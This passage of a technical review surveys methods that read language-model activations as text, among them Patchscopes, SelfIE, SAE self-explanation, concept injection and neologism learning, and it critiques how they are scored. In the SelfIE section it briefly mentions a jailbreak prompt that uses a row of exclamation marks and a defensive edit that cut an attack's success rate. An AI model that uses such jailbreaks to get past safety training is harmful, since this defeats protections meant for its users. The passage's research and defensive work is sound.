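Gurnee and colleagues define a vector's J-space component as the part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. They usually use at most 25 J-lens vectors, about as many as they find meaningfully active at once. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, this component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at the layers where the lens works.

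Concept vectors are no easier to approximate in words. To build one, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This is close to the difference-of-averages recipe. Although the concept has a known name, the J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the vector and its best approximation in words.

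They then tested what each part does. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped that item for another as it did so. They gave every change the same magnitude so that the larger part had no advantage.

| What they exchanged | Target among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
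| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when they held the J-lens amounts fixed, so even this small effect had passed through the J-space in later layers. The division was less sharp for two-step questions. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space amounts fixed.

The method partly guarantees this result, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output. It is less obvious that such a small part of the vector would carry nearly all of the effect on reports and most of the effect on silent reasoning. The result partly supports Moayeri and colleagues' conjecture, because it suggests that a vector for a notion contains a component that an existing model can turn into the right word. But a faithful description of that component leaves most of the vector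 undescribed.

How much this matters depends on what the rest contains, since a component may account for much of the variance but have little meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly represented syntax and other low-level information. But the line-length experiment shows that the model can also hold useful information in a form that the J-lens misses.

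The J-lens keeps some of the older method's weaknesses. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the linear approximation fails there. Some readouts in later layers also make no sense to the researchers. The basic version still gives single tokens, though the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, which a sentence could. Letting the model generate whole phrases from the vector avoids that restriction, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that it brings a greater risk of text with no basis in the vector.

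## Feeding an activation to a language model's own text generation

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 produce whole sentences instead of lists of single tokens. They insert activations into a language model's computation and let it generate text, without training the model.

### Stopping an encoder early

Some language models have two halves. The encoder turns the input into vectors, one per token, and the decoder writes the output while its attention heads look up information in the vectors from the encoder's last layer. The logit lens can't read the encoder, because no unembedding matrix follows it. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use the whole decoder as the lens instead. They stop the encoder at layer $i$, apply the normalisation that usually follows its last layer, and let the decoder write from the result:

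$$\text{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \text{Dec}\left(\text{norm}(\text{Enc}_i(x))\right)$$

If $i$ is the last layer, this is just the ordinary model.

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-following model from Google, for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. Each size has 24 encoder layers. With normal capitalisation, all three gave more correct answers from some middle layer than from the last one. With the question in lower case, the last layer was best for all three. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause. Flan-T5 splits 188 of the 193 names into several tokens when they are in lower case, compared with 87 when capitalised, and the encoder may have to reassemble a name before it can retrieve the capital.

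The outputs for a single question can change erratically from layer to layer. For Colombia, the three-billion-parameter version repeated the question at layers 3 and 8, then gave "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá" at layer 12, "Colombians are a very friendly people" at layer 16, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and "bogota" at the last layer. This is probably because the decoder works better on vectors from some layers than from others, and produces loosely related text when it works badly, rather than because the answer disappeared from the encoder's vectors after layer 12 and later returned.

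A second experiment used a small model with six encoder layers, trained to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. Each of five variables can be true, false or left out, so there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$ well-formed answers. For an average formula, 29% of these are correct, which sets the chance level. Outputs from the first two layers scored below chance. Outputs from layer 3 could solve simple conjunctions, such as "a and not b", but not formulas that required exactly one of two statements to be true. For those formulas, they tended to treat each variable separately, marking it false if it followed a "not" and true otherwise. This shortcut appeared in at least one half of the formula in 87% of cases, and in both halves in 53%. This is decent evidence that the model first collects information about each variable and combines it later.

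In the same experiment, the decoder still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order when the researchers fed it random noise. That order came from the decoder's prior, so a well-formed answer is not evidence that the decoder could read the vectors.

DecoderLens also passes on a vector for every input token, so it reads the state of a whole layer. Someone with a single concept vector needs a way to insert only that vector.

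### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) inserts one vector into a second prompt. It calls the run that produces the vector the source and the run that reads it the target, so "target prompt" and "target layer" below refer to the reader model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the source model $M$ on a source prompt $S$ and record the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$.
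2. Apply a mapping $f$. This can be the identity if both runs use the same model, but different models need a fitted map.
3. Run the reader model $M^*$ on a target prompt $T$, which contains a placeholder token at position $i^*$, as far as layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's vector, continue the run from there, and let the model write.

The overwriting step is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

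A Patchscope consists of the five choices $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$. The logit lens is the case where $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. The target prompt then has no effect, because no layers remain in which the inserted vector could interact with it. The tuned lens differs only in using a fitted $f$.

The method is flexible because the researcher can choose the target prompt. With "The largest city in x", for example, the researcher can replace the activation at "x" with the activation for "States" from a passage about the United States and see whether the model continues with "New York City". The target prompt doesn't include the source passage, so anything specific to that passage has to come through the vector. But the layers after the insertion can add information, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the method reveals whether information can be decoded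 from the vector with the help of those layers, not that the vector already contains all of it.

Their simplest prompt encourages the model to repeat whatever it receives. It has the form

$$\text{tok}_1 \rightarrow \text{tok}_1;\ \text{tok}_2 \rightarrow \text{tok}_2;\ \ldots;\ \text{tok}_k$$

where the tokens are random and the inserted vector replaces the last one. A prompt might read "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?", with the vector in place of the question mark. They used it to predict a model's next token from its middle layers, inserting each vector at the layer it came from. From layer 10 upwards, it matched the model's final choice more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens in all four models they tried, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10 all three methods did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

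The comparison may somewhat favor the identity prompt, because the tested version of the tuned lens was a least-squares fit to last-layer vectors from 10,000 examples, far less data than Belrose and colleagues used. Still, the identity prompt has no fitted parameters and did well against a method with millions.

### Watching a name come together

A name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" spans several tokens, and the model has to combine them before it can use what it has learned about the person. Ghandeharioun and colleagues traced this process by recording the activation of the last token, "Wales", at successive layers. Their target prompt listed three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended with "x", which they overwrote. Vicuna 13B wrote the following:

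| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), followed by biographical details |

At layer 1, the vector contains little information from earlier tokens, so it reads as "Wales" alone. By layer 4 it seems to include "Princess of", and by layer 6 the whole name. A list of top tokens would be unlikely to show this progression as clearly.

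They tested whether this holds more generally by comparing the generated descriptions of 200 popular and 200 obscure names with those on Wikipedia. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Descriptions of obscure names were much worse, as one would expect.

Some traces include information that isn't in the vector. For "Will Smith", the layer-1 vector led Vicuna to write "sonian" and describe the Smithsonian museum, while Pythia 12B described the gunmaker Smith & Wesson. The trace for "Queen Victoria" began with the lingerie company Victoria's Secret. The vectors at that layer probably encode little more than "Smith" or "Victoria", and the model generating the text completed them with a familiar phrase. The traces are therefore not evidence that the model represents a museum before it represents the actor. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites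 the study Faithful-Patchscopes, which found that familiar associations can override the contextual information in an inserted activation.

The method also causes part of the decline after layer 5. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described the hotel chain at layers 2 to 4 and the celebrity at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". When a researcher inserts a vector at layer 7, the placeholder "x" keeps its own vectors at all the layers below. Each new token also passes through those layers, where attention heads can read the original "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. The text from layer 7 on therefore describes the prompt, even though the source vector may have encoded Paris Hilton well.

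### Extracting attributes

The main quantitative test compared Patchscopes with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict an attribute from an activation. The source model was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and the source prompts were Wikipedia passages that mentioned a subject, such as a company. The researchers took the activation at the subject's last token from a source layer and inserted it, at a target layer, into the processing of a prompt meant to elicit an attribute, such as the company's chief executive. They counted the Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, and averaged the results over source layers.

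| Attribute | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| General category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The Patchscope was significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve attributes and significantly worse on one. Its advantage was largest in early layers. It sometimes did worse than the probe in late layers, where activations shift towards predicting the next token.

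The largest gaps are due more to the probes' limits than to Patchscopes' strengths. A probe can only choose among answers in its training examples, and most chief executives run a single company, so the right name would often be missing from the list. In an appendix, the probes score 0% on national capitals and on people's fathers, which have the same problem. The two methods are much closer on attributes with a few recurring answers, such as an athlete's position. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 data points, very few for training a classifier. Patchscopes has the advantage of not needing a list of answers, but the table doesn't show that it finds information an adequately trained probe would miss.

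The researchers also kept only the examples that GPT-J could answer when it read the subject's name in an ordinary prompt. The vector therefore only had to identify the subject, and the model reading it could supply the rest. When Li and colleagues repeated this type of test on a newer Llama model, Patchscopes scored 38% on average, while the same model scored 64% from the text alone.

### Repairing two-step questions

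Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used Patchscopes to correct a model's mistakes. A model may correctly name the company that created Visual Basic Script, and name Microsoft's chief executive, but fail when one question combines the two steps. This may be because "Microsoft" emerges only after the layers that would look up its chief executive.

They ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" by itself, took the activation of its last token, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". Inserting the vector at an earlier layer than it came from lets the model process its own intermediate answer as if it were a name in the prompt. Of 1,104 two-step questions, 46 had steps that Vicuna 13B could answer separately. On these, the ordinary model got 19.57% right, adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 35.71%, and the Patchscope reached 50%. (The middle figure isn't a whole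 number of questions out of 46, so it presumably comes from a slightly different set.)

The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the comparison is uneven. They counted a success if any combination of source and target layer produced the answer. With 40 layers, that allows 1,600 attempts per question, while the ordinary model had one. With the step-by-step prompt, the model had only 20 tokens to write out its steps and reach the answer. Of the 46 questions, 33 began with a food and asked for the capital, largest city, language or currency of its country, so a fairly small set of answers would cover most of the test.

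The pattern of successes is stronger evidence than their total number. Most came from inserting the vector at layers 6 to 16, and more came from target layers at or before the source layer than after it. This fits the idea that the insertion gives the intermediate answer another pass through the earlier layers, and lucky guesses would not obviously produce the same pattern.

### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at the same time. They reasoned that a chat model can summarise a message, so it may also be able to summarise a vector that stands in for one. They used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, as both source and reader. The prompt had five copies of a placeholder token in place of the user's message, and at layer 3 they overwrote all five with the same activation. The reply started with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", and the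 model wrote the rest.

Such a model tends to keep writing after it has run out of information. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have encoded the whole statement or only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevance score for each generated token $t_i$:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far, and $h$ is the inserted vector. The second probability comes from a run without the insertion. If "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.59, so the vector was responsible for the word. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.92 with the vector and 0.90 without it. Its score is then only 0.02, and the word would probably have appeared anyway.

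This directly measures the decoder's prior, which the experiment on class vectors did not do. But the score can understate or overstate how well a word describes the vector. Once "Mount" is in the text, "Everest" may be likely even without the vector, so it would get a modest score even if the vector encodes Everest specifically. A high score shows that the vector caused the word, but the word may still not describe what the vector encodes. For example, the score will be high if the activation for "Smith" causes the reader to write "sonian".

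The main measurement used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. The model read a description of rooms and actions, and the researchers took the activation at the last mention of an object, such as a wooden door. They gave this activation to the reader and asked it to choose between two states, such as "open" and "closed", in random order. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was higher for activations from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples was about as accurate. The researchers had balanced the data so that a probe given only the object or only the description could do no better than guess. Assuming that doors are usually closed therefore shouldn't help, which makes this better evidence than most tests of attributes. But choosing between two options supplied in the prompt is much easier than giving an open-ended description.

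The open-ended results are mostly examples. For a physics question about syrup, the readouts went from "glittery" to thickness and then to viscosity. For a prompt that used a row of exclamation marks to get around the model's safety training, readouts from early layers were about urgency, and readouts from later layers were about a user in crisis. These are plausible accounts of what happened, but Chen and colleagues did not test them by changing those particular vectors.

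The SelfIE researchers tested some readouts by using them to edit the model. In one experiment, every prompt told the model to value humans above aliens. The researchers adjusted a single layer so that its output moved towards a vector that SelfIE had described in terms of equality. Afterwards, 96 of 100 answers to new scenarios treated the two species equally, compared with none before. The same edit with randomly chosen vectors produced 1 such answer in 100. In this case, at least, the descriptions were good enough to identify a vector with the intended effect. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted layer 15 to avoid vectors that decoded to harmful material, using only one request, which asked for instructions to make a petrol bomb. The success rate of a known attack on 388 other harmful requests fell from 89.06% to 4.4%, and the model still answered 95.85% of a set of unrelated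 facts correctly.

### How the settings change the answer

All these results depend on settings that the vector does not determine. One is the source layer, which affects what information can be read out. An activation from a late layer may contain more information about the next word than about its own token, and one from a very early layer may represent only the last piece of a name.

The target layer affects how much of the vector's information reaches the output. Attention heads have to move that information from the placeholder to the position where the model writes, and they can do so only in the layers after the insertion. In SelfIE's TextWorld test, inserting the vector before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later. Late insertion also gives the original placeholder more layers in which to contaminate the text.

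The wording of the prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. A request to summarise a message produces a summary, and a list of names with descriptions produces another description, even if the vector encodes nothing like a message or a name. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SelfIE as an untrained baseline but asks for the meaning of a word. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) replaces the summary request with the specific question to be answered, and describes its version of Patchscopes as an adaptation. Scores for "SelfIE" or "Patchscopes" in different papers may therefore come from quite different procedures. Changes within one format seem to matter less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got stable results with five random versions of the identity prompt, although removing the examples made the prompt less effective.

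The model reading the vector also has to follow the prompt. In 27% of TextWorld cases, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did not follow the instruction to choose between the two states, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Among the answers that did follow it, the small model was about as accurate as the large one. So a small model can give a poor readout because it has trouble following instructions, even if the vector contains the information.

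The vector's length matters because each layer adds its output to the vector. In most current models, the layer reads a normalised copy, so the length barely affects what the layer computes, but it does affect how much the output changes the vector's direction. If a layer adds $(0, 1)$, a vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original, while $(10, 0)$ becomes $(10, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.995. Later layers therefore have too little effect on a vector that is too long, and their outputs soon outweigh one that is too short. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, so an activation moved from layer 40 to layer 3 can be too long. SelfIE and the same-model version of Patchscopes insert activations at their original length. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a related finding that a model's ability to detect a concept inserted into its activations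 depends on the layer and the strength of the insertion. Choosing a length is harder for feature directions, which *Self-explaining SAE features* inserts in a similar way, because they have no natural length.

### Counting a hit at any layer

The rule used to score Patchscopes in the attribute test has a large effect on the results. If the reader has $n$ target layers, the researcher obtains $n$ texts for each vector and counts a success if any of them contains the answer. Suppose that the vector is useless and each text has a probability $p$ of containing the answer by luck. If the texts are independent, the probability of at least one hit is

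$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a method has an independent 2% chance of giving the correct answer at each of a model's 32 layers, and one correct layer is enough to count as a success, its expected score is $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$, or 48%.

| Chance of a lucky hit at one layer | Chance of at least one in 32 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 97% |

The 32 texts aren't really independent, because neighbouring layers often give nearly the same output. If they amounted to only eight separate guesses, the 2% chance would rise to about 15% instead of 48%. But the inflation can also be larger than the formula gives. If there are 50 equally likely answers and every layer produces a different one, the chance of a hit is 32/50, or 64%. In the two-step experiment, any of 1,600 layer pairs could count, so even a 0.1% chance per pair would give a hit in about 80% of cases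 if the attempts were independent.

Li and colleagues' 38% average for Patchscopes used the any-layer rule. When they took the activation from layer 15 and inserted it only at the reader's first layer, the average over the same six attributes fell to about 10%, and accuracy on the sport an athlete plays fell from 73% to 16%. The 10% probably understates what the method can do, since the first layer may not be the best place to insert a vector. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the successes on attributes with few possible answers, such as sports and board games, were due to chance. The any-layer average was also unstable, rising from 38% to 49% when they ran the same evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate graphics cards.

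Selecting the layer in advance avoids most of this inflation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* runs both methods at every layer, picks the best layer on a validation set, and tests that layer on other examples. Another option is to keep the any-layer rule but add a shuffled control like the one for the class vectors, this time using activations from the wrong subjects.

A researcher applying the any-layer rule to an unknown vector would get 32 different texts, perhaps including ones about a museum, a gunmaker and an actor, and would have no way to tell which was correct.

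## Reading directions instead of whole activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE mostly read activations that a model computed from some text. The vectors in Moayeri and colleagues' conjecture each stand for a concept, and no text makes a model produce one in isolation. In a language model, such vectors include sparse autoencoder features and differences between average activations. A researcher can insert one of these directions at a placeholder in the same way, but doing so raises two new difficulties.

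One is that a direction has no natural length, so someone has to choose how strongly to insert it.

The other is that a direction lacks whatever all activations have in common. One can write an activation roughly as

$$h = \mu + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation at that layer, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $a_i$ is the amount of it. A feature is a single $d_i$, without $\mu$. Suppose that every activation at some layer has a 3 on the first axis, and that the second axis stands for "lion". Text about lions gives $(3, 1)$ and other text gives $(3, 0)$, so the lion direction is $(0, 1)$. Its cosine with the lion activation is only 0.32, and stretching it to $(0, 10)$ doesn't change that. Adding $(3, 0)$ to it gives exactly $(3, 1)$.

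Leaving out the average helps the logit lens, because the average could distort the ranking of the tokens. It may be a drawback when the vector has to pass through many layers, since those layers were trained on vectors that contain the average.

### Asking a model what a feature means

For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which it uses to measure how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which it adds when it rebuilds the activation. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a research post from 2024, reads the decoder vectors of features in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt is a question about the meaning of the word "X", followed by the start of an answer. The researchers replace the activation at "X" in layer 2 with the decoder vector times a scale, and the model finishes the answer.

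The usual way to label a feature is to collect the passages where it is most active and have a larger language model find the pattern. This requires recording the feature's activity on millions of tokens. Self-explanation needs only the vector and the model it came from.

When the scale is too low, the model gives contradictory explanations, probably because the signal is too weak to detect. When it is too high, the model gives definitions vague enough to fit almost any word. The text is fluent in both cases, so the researchers looked for scores they could use to choose a good scale without knowing the right answer.

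Their first score, self-similarity, is the cosine between the feature and the activation of the last prompt token at layer 16. A high value suggests that information about the feature has reached the place where the model starts to write. But self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. The second score is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer:

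$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the model gives one token all the probability and 3 bits if it splits the probability equally among eight tokens. Entropy often dips at scales between 30 and 50, and the dip frequently coincides with the best explanation. However, entropy is usually lowest at a smaller scale, sometimes at 0, where the feature is absent. The researchers therefore combined the two scores by rescaling them and taking a weighted difference. The combined score ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either score did alone.

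To measure agreement with conventional labels, they took half of the features of one autoencoder at layer 6, dropped those with low self-similarity, and generated 32 explanations for each at scales from 0 to 200. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged that the explanations agreed with the conventional label for about 51% of features when it had all 32, and about 54% when it had only the top three. (If one match were enough, 32 explanations could not do worse than three of the same ones, so the judge presumably weighed them together.)

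The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements themselves, once with a forgiving standard and once with a strict one.

| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the conventional label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 35 | 39 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Under the forgiving standard, self-explanation was right in 68 cases and the conventional label in 44. Under the strict standard, the counts were 59 and 60. Both methods were right in more than a third of these supposed disagreements, so the judge's 51% is probably too low. But the conventional labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples. The researchers also used their own judgement, which they described as potentially very inaccurate, in place of a ground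 truth.

In a minor failure, a feature is most active on the word "compile", and the model explained what compiling means without giving the word. A more serious failure involves a feature that is active on any word starting with "Char". The model described gifts (as in "charity") and things that are charming, and a reader could not work out the real pattern from those definitions. The prompt is designed to elicit a meaning, so the model produces one even if the feature is about spelling. A second prompt, an instruction to repeat "X" four times, partly recovered "Char".

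Low self-similarity catches many failures but not all. One feature had a high score although both prompts failed on it, and suitable thresholds seem to differ between layers. A reader who tried the post's more complex examples in the released notebook reported that many gave different results from those described. For example, a feature listed as "opposites" produced references to the People's Republic of China. The reader may have loaded the wrong model or layer, but the examples are not easy to reproduce.

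### Fitting one shift for every direction

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, kept this kind of prompt and fitted a small map, or adapter, in front of it. The language model itself stays frozen. The simplest version that works well is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every input. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this makes 4,097 fitted numbers. The researchers scale each direction to length 1, apply the adapter, and put the result in place of the placeholder's embedding, before the first layer. They adjust $\alpha$ and $b$ until the frozen model gives a high probability to a known description of the direction.

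This is a borderline case because this adapter learns from tens of thousands of pairs of vectors and descriptions, whereas Moayeri and colleagues fitted their aligner without any descriptions. But the decoder doesn't change, so the results show what an existing model can do with a direction supplied in a suitable form.

The pairs came from sparse autoencoder features with their conventional labels and from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, the researchers built a vector at layer 19 much as Gurnee and colleagues did, by subtracting an average from the activation that follows a "Tell me about" request. They also had a Claude model write several descriptions for each topic.

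In the topic test, the frozen model describes the direction of a topic that the adapter was not trained on. A separate text-embedding model then ranks all the topics by their similarity to the description. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the right topic comes first. Recall@1 was 94% with an adapter that used a full matrix in place of the single number $\alpha$, and 1% without an adapter.

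These figures use the best of six scales, and choosing the best one requires knowing the right topic. With a single fixed scale, the full-matrix adapter still reached 82.9%, while the untrained readout fell to 0.04%. So the choice of scale explains very little of the gap between them.

Pepper and colleagues compared versions of the adapter by their loss on held-out descriptions to see which part of it matters. A lower loss means the frozen model assigned the correct description a higher probability.

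| Adapter | Fitted numbers | Loss, feature labels | Loss, topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and shift | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scale, shift and a small matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and shift | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

Adding the bias vector $b$ lowers the loss on feature labels by 2.76, compared with 3.22 for the best adapter, so the paper attributes 85% of the gain to the bias vector. The same calculation for topics gives about 80%. The full matrix overfits on features, where its training loss falls to 0.64, but not on topics. Pepper and colleagues explain the difference by noting that about 200 dimensions contain over 90% of the variation between topic vectors, while features fill nearly the whole space.

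### What the shift might be doing

The shift is the same for every direction, so it carries no information about which topic a vector represents. Yet with only a scale and a shift, Llama's recall@1 was 79%. Picking one topic out of 49,637 takes nearly 16 bits of information, which must come from the vector. In this model, at least, topic vectors were in a form that the frozen network could put into words, which supports the conjecture, and the untrained readout failed for some other reason.

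One possible reason is the missing average. The placeholder normally holds a token's embedding, and a bare direction may be far from anything the first layers can process. The shift would then move it into the range they can process, as adding $(3, 0)$ did for the lion direction.

But the shift may also act as an instruction. The loss depends on wording, and the labels are short phrases, while an untrained readout tends to produce rambling dictionary definitions. A shift that only made the model write short phrases would lower the loss considerably, so a shift that gives 85% of the improvement in loss may give less of the improvement in meaning.

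Several of Pepper and colleagues' results suggest that the shift acts as an instruction. When they gave the adapter a vector of zeros, so that only the shift remained, Llama still produced typical labels. With an adapter trained on topics, it described the composer of *Eugene Onegin*, and with one trained on features, it described an assistant that provides a list of options. They also trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. All of the output was in capitals at a low scale, where the shift dominates, compared with 1.4% at the highest scale.

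One adapter for all 32 layers activated the right feature in 65.7% of attempts, slightly more than the 64.7% for 32 separate adapters. If the shift mainly corrected for the position of activations at a given layer, each layer should need its own. The shift learned from feature labels also works poorly on topics. Its recall@1 was about 9%, compared with 79% for the shift learned from topics, even though both put vectors into the same place in the same model.

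The two explanations are compatible, and I would expect both effects to contribute.

A direct test would be to replace the learned $b$ with the average token embedding, which requires no descriptions, and specify the desired format in the written prompt. If this recovered most of the gain, the untrained readout would need only a trivial correction.

The simple shift also works much less well in other models:

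| Model | No adapter | Scale and shift | Full matrix and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 79.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | not given | 46.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 8.3% | 52.6% |

In Qwen, most of the success depends on adding a matrix, which can change the directions themselves. Adding a small matrix to the scale and shift is enough to reach 51.3%. The evidence that a shift makes a concept readable is therefore strong for Llama but rather weak for Qwen.

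The untrained readout does better on features than the contrast between 94% and 1% suggests. To test feature labels, Pepper and colleagues had the model write short conversations that fit each label and counted how many activated the feature. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, untrained explanations succeeded 48% of the time, conventional labels 50%, and the best adapter 70%. This test is much easier than identifying one topic among 50,000, because a conversation passes if it activates the feature at all.

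One feature shows what an adapter can add. The feature's conventional label, about completing a code snippet, succeeded 2% of the time. At three scales, the untrained readout described a small hill, a device that reports events, and a formal meeting. The adapter's descriptions, all about event handlers in code, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect. But the untrained answer about a device is close to the right idea, and someone who saw only the three answers would have had no reason to prefer it.

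### Adding a direction and asking about it

Overwriting a placeholder removes everything that was there. The alternative is to add the direction to an activation that the model has computed normally:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The average then stays in place, but someone still has to choose the strength $\alpha$. Lindsey (2026) calls this method concept injection and used it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states.

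He made the vectors from 50 random words, using the same "Tell me about" method. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so in half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the production models gave a false positive in 100 trials without an injection, but some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did.

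Two controls make a trivial explanation less likely. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when the vectors were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

When the goal is to decode a vector, whether the model names the right concept matters more than whether it detects the vector. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it may name bread without having noticed anything unusual. This would undermine a claim about introspection, but the word would still be right. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey rightly counts this as a failure of introspection, but a reader could still have learned from the reply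 what the vector stood for.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama, the highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false positive in a few dozen trials without an injection.

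The wrong guesses are the most useful result because they show the decoder's prior with unusually little influence from the injected concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, and Lederman and Mahowald found no relation in content between the two. An answer of "apple" from Qwen is therefore almost no evidence about the vector, while "volcano" would be worth following up.

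They also stopped the injection at the end of the question in some trials. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names usually came later in the reply than wrong guesses. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and that the correct name comes from the continued injection.

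Even the claim that models detect injected thoughts is disputed. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed most introspective, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) argues that in small open models, a general shift towards answering "yes" confounds the detection question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found almost no such shift on factual questions, but a larger shift on some confusing questions than on the introspective ones.

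### Describing a word that training invented

A third kind of vector comes from training a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and froze everything except its embedding. They appended "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions and trained the embedding on replies that had some property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. The resulting concept vector is already a word embedding, so it can be inserted into a prompt without any special method.

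They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it described responses that lack complete, coherent or meaningful content, although the training had included no descriptions. To test such a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

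On average across seven properties, the new words themselves closed 92% of the gap. Long descriptions closed 83%, but the first synonym the model produced closed only 25%.

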